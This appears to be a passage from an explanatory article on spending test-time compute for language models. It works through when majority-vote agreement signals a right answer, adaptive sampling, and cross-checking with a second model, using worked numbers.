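In the worst case, the chance of a right answer on the 120 unanimous questions is still 50%. If 84 of these answers were right, agreement would raise the chance to 70%, but only 16 of the other 80 answers could then be right, because the whole band averages 50%.

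Spreading the samples evenly is also wasteful. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) recommends deciding step by step which questions need more samples. If the system stopped sampling a question once its first three new answers agreed, it would need about 1,050 generations instead of 2,000, but about a quarter of the 50 questions with two competing answers would look unanimous by chance.

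A second model is a better use of the budget for the unanimous questions. Suppose it repeats a tenth of the first model's consistent errors, close to the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, and correctly answers 90% of the 60 questions the first model got right. It would agree with the first model on 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and disagree on 6 right answers and 54 wrong ones. One answer per question from the second model would therefore change the chance that the first model is right from 50% to 90% if they agree, or to 10% if they disagree.

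That estimate is probably optimistic, because a second model can give the same wrong answer once without giving it every time, and errors in the band may be more widely shared than errors in general. But using the second model takes little compute. If it is five times as large as the first, 120 answers from it take about as much compute as 600 from the first.

Of the 50 questions with two competing answers, 30 involve a missing fact and 20 are ambiguous, but a system that only counts answers can't distinguish the two kinds. A second model or a reference source can settle the 30 with a missing fact. On the ambiguous ones, a second model would also pick an answer, and the system might treat the question as settled when the user meant the other reading.
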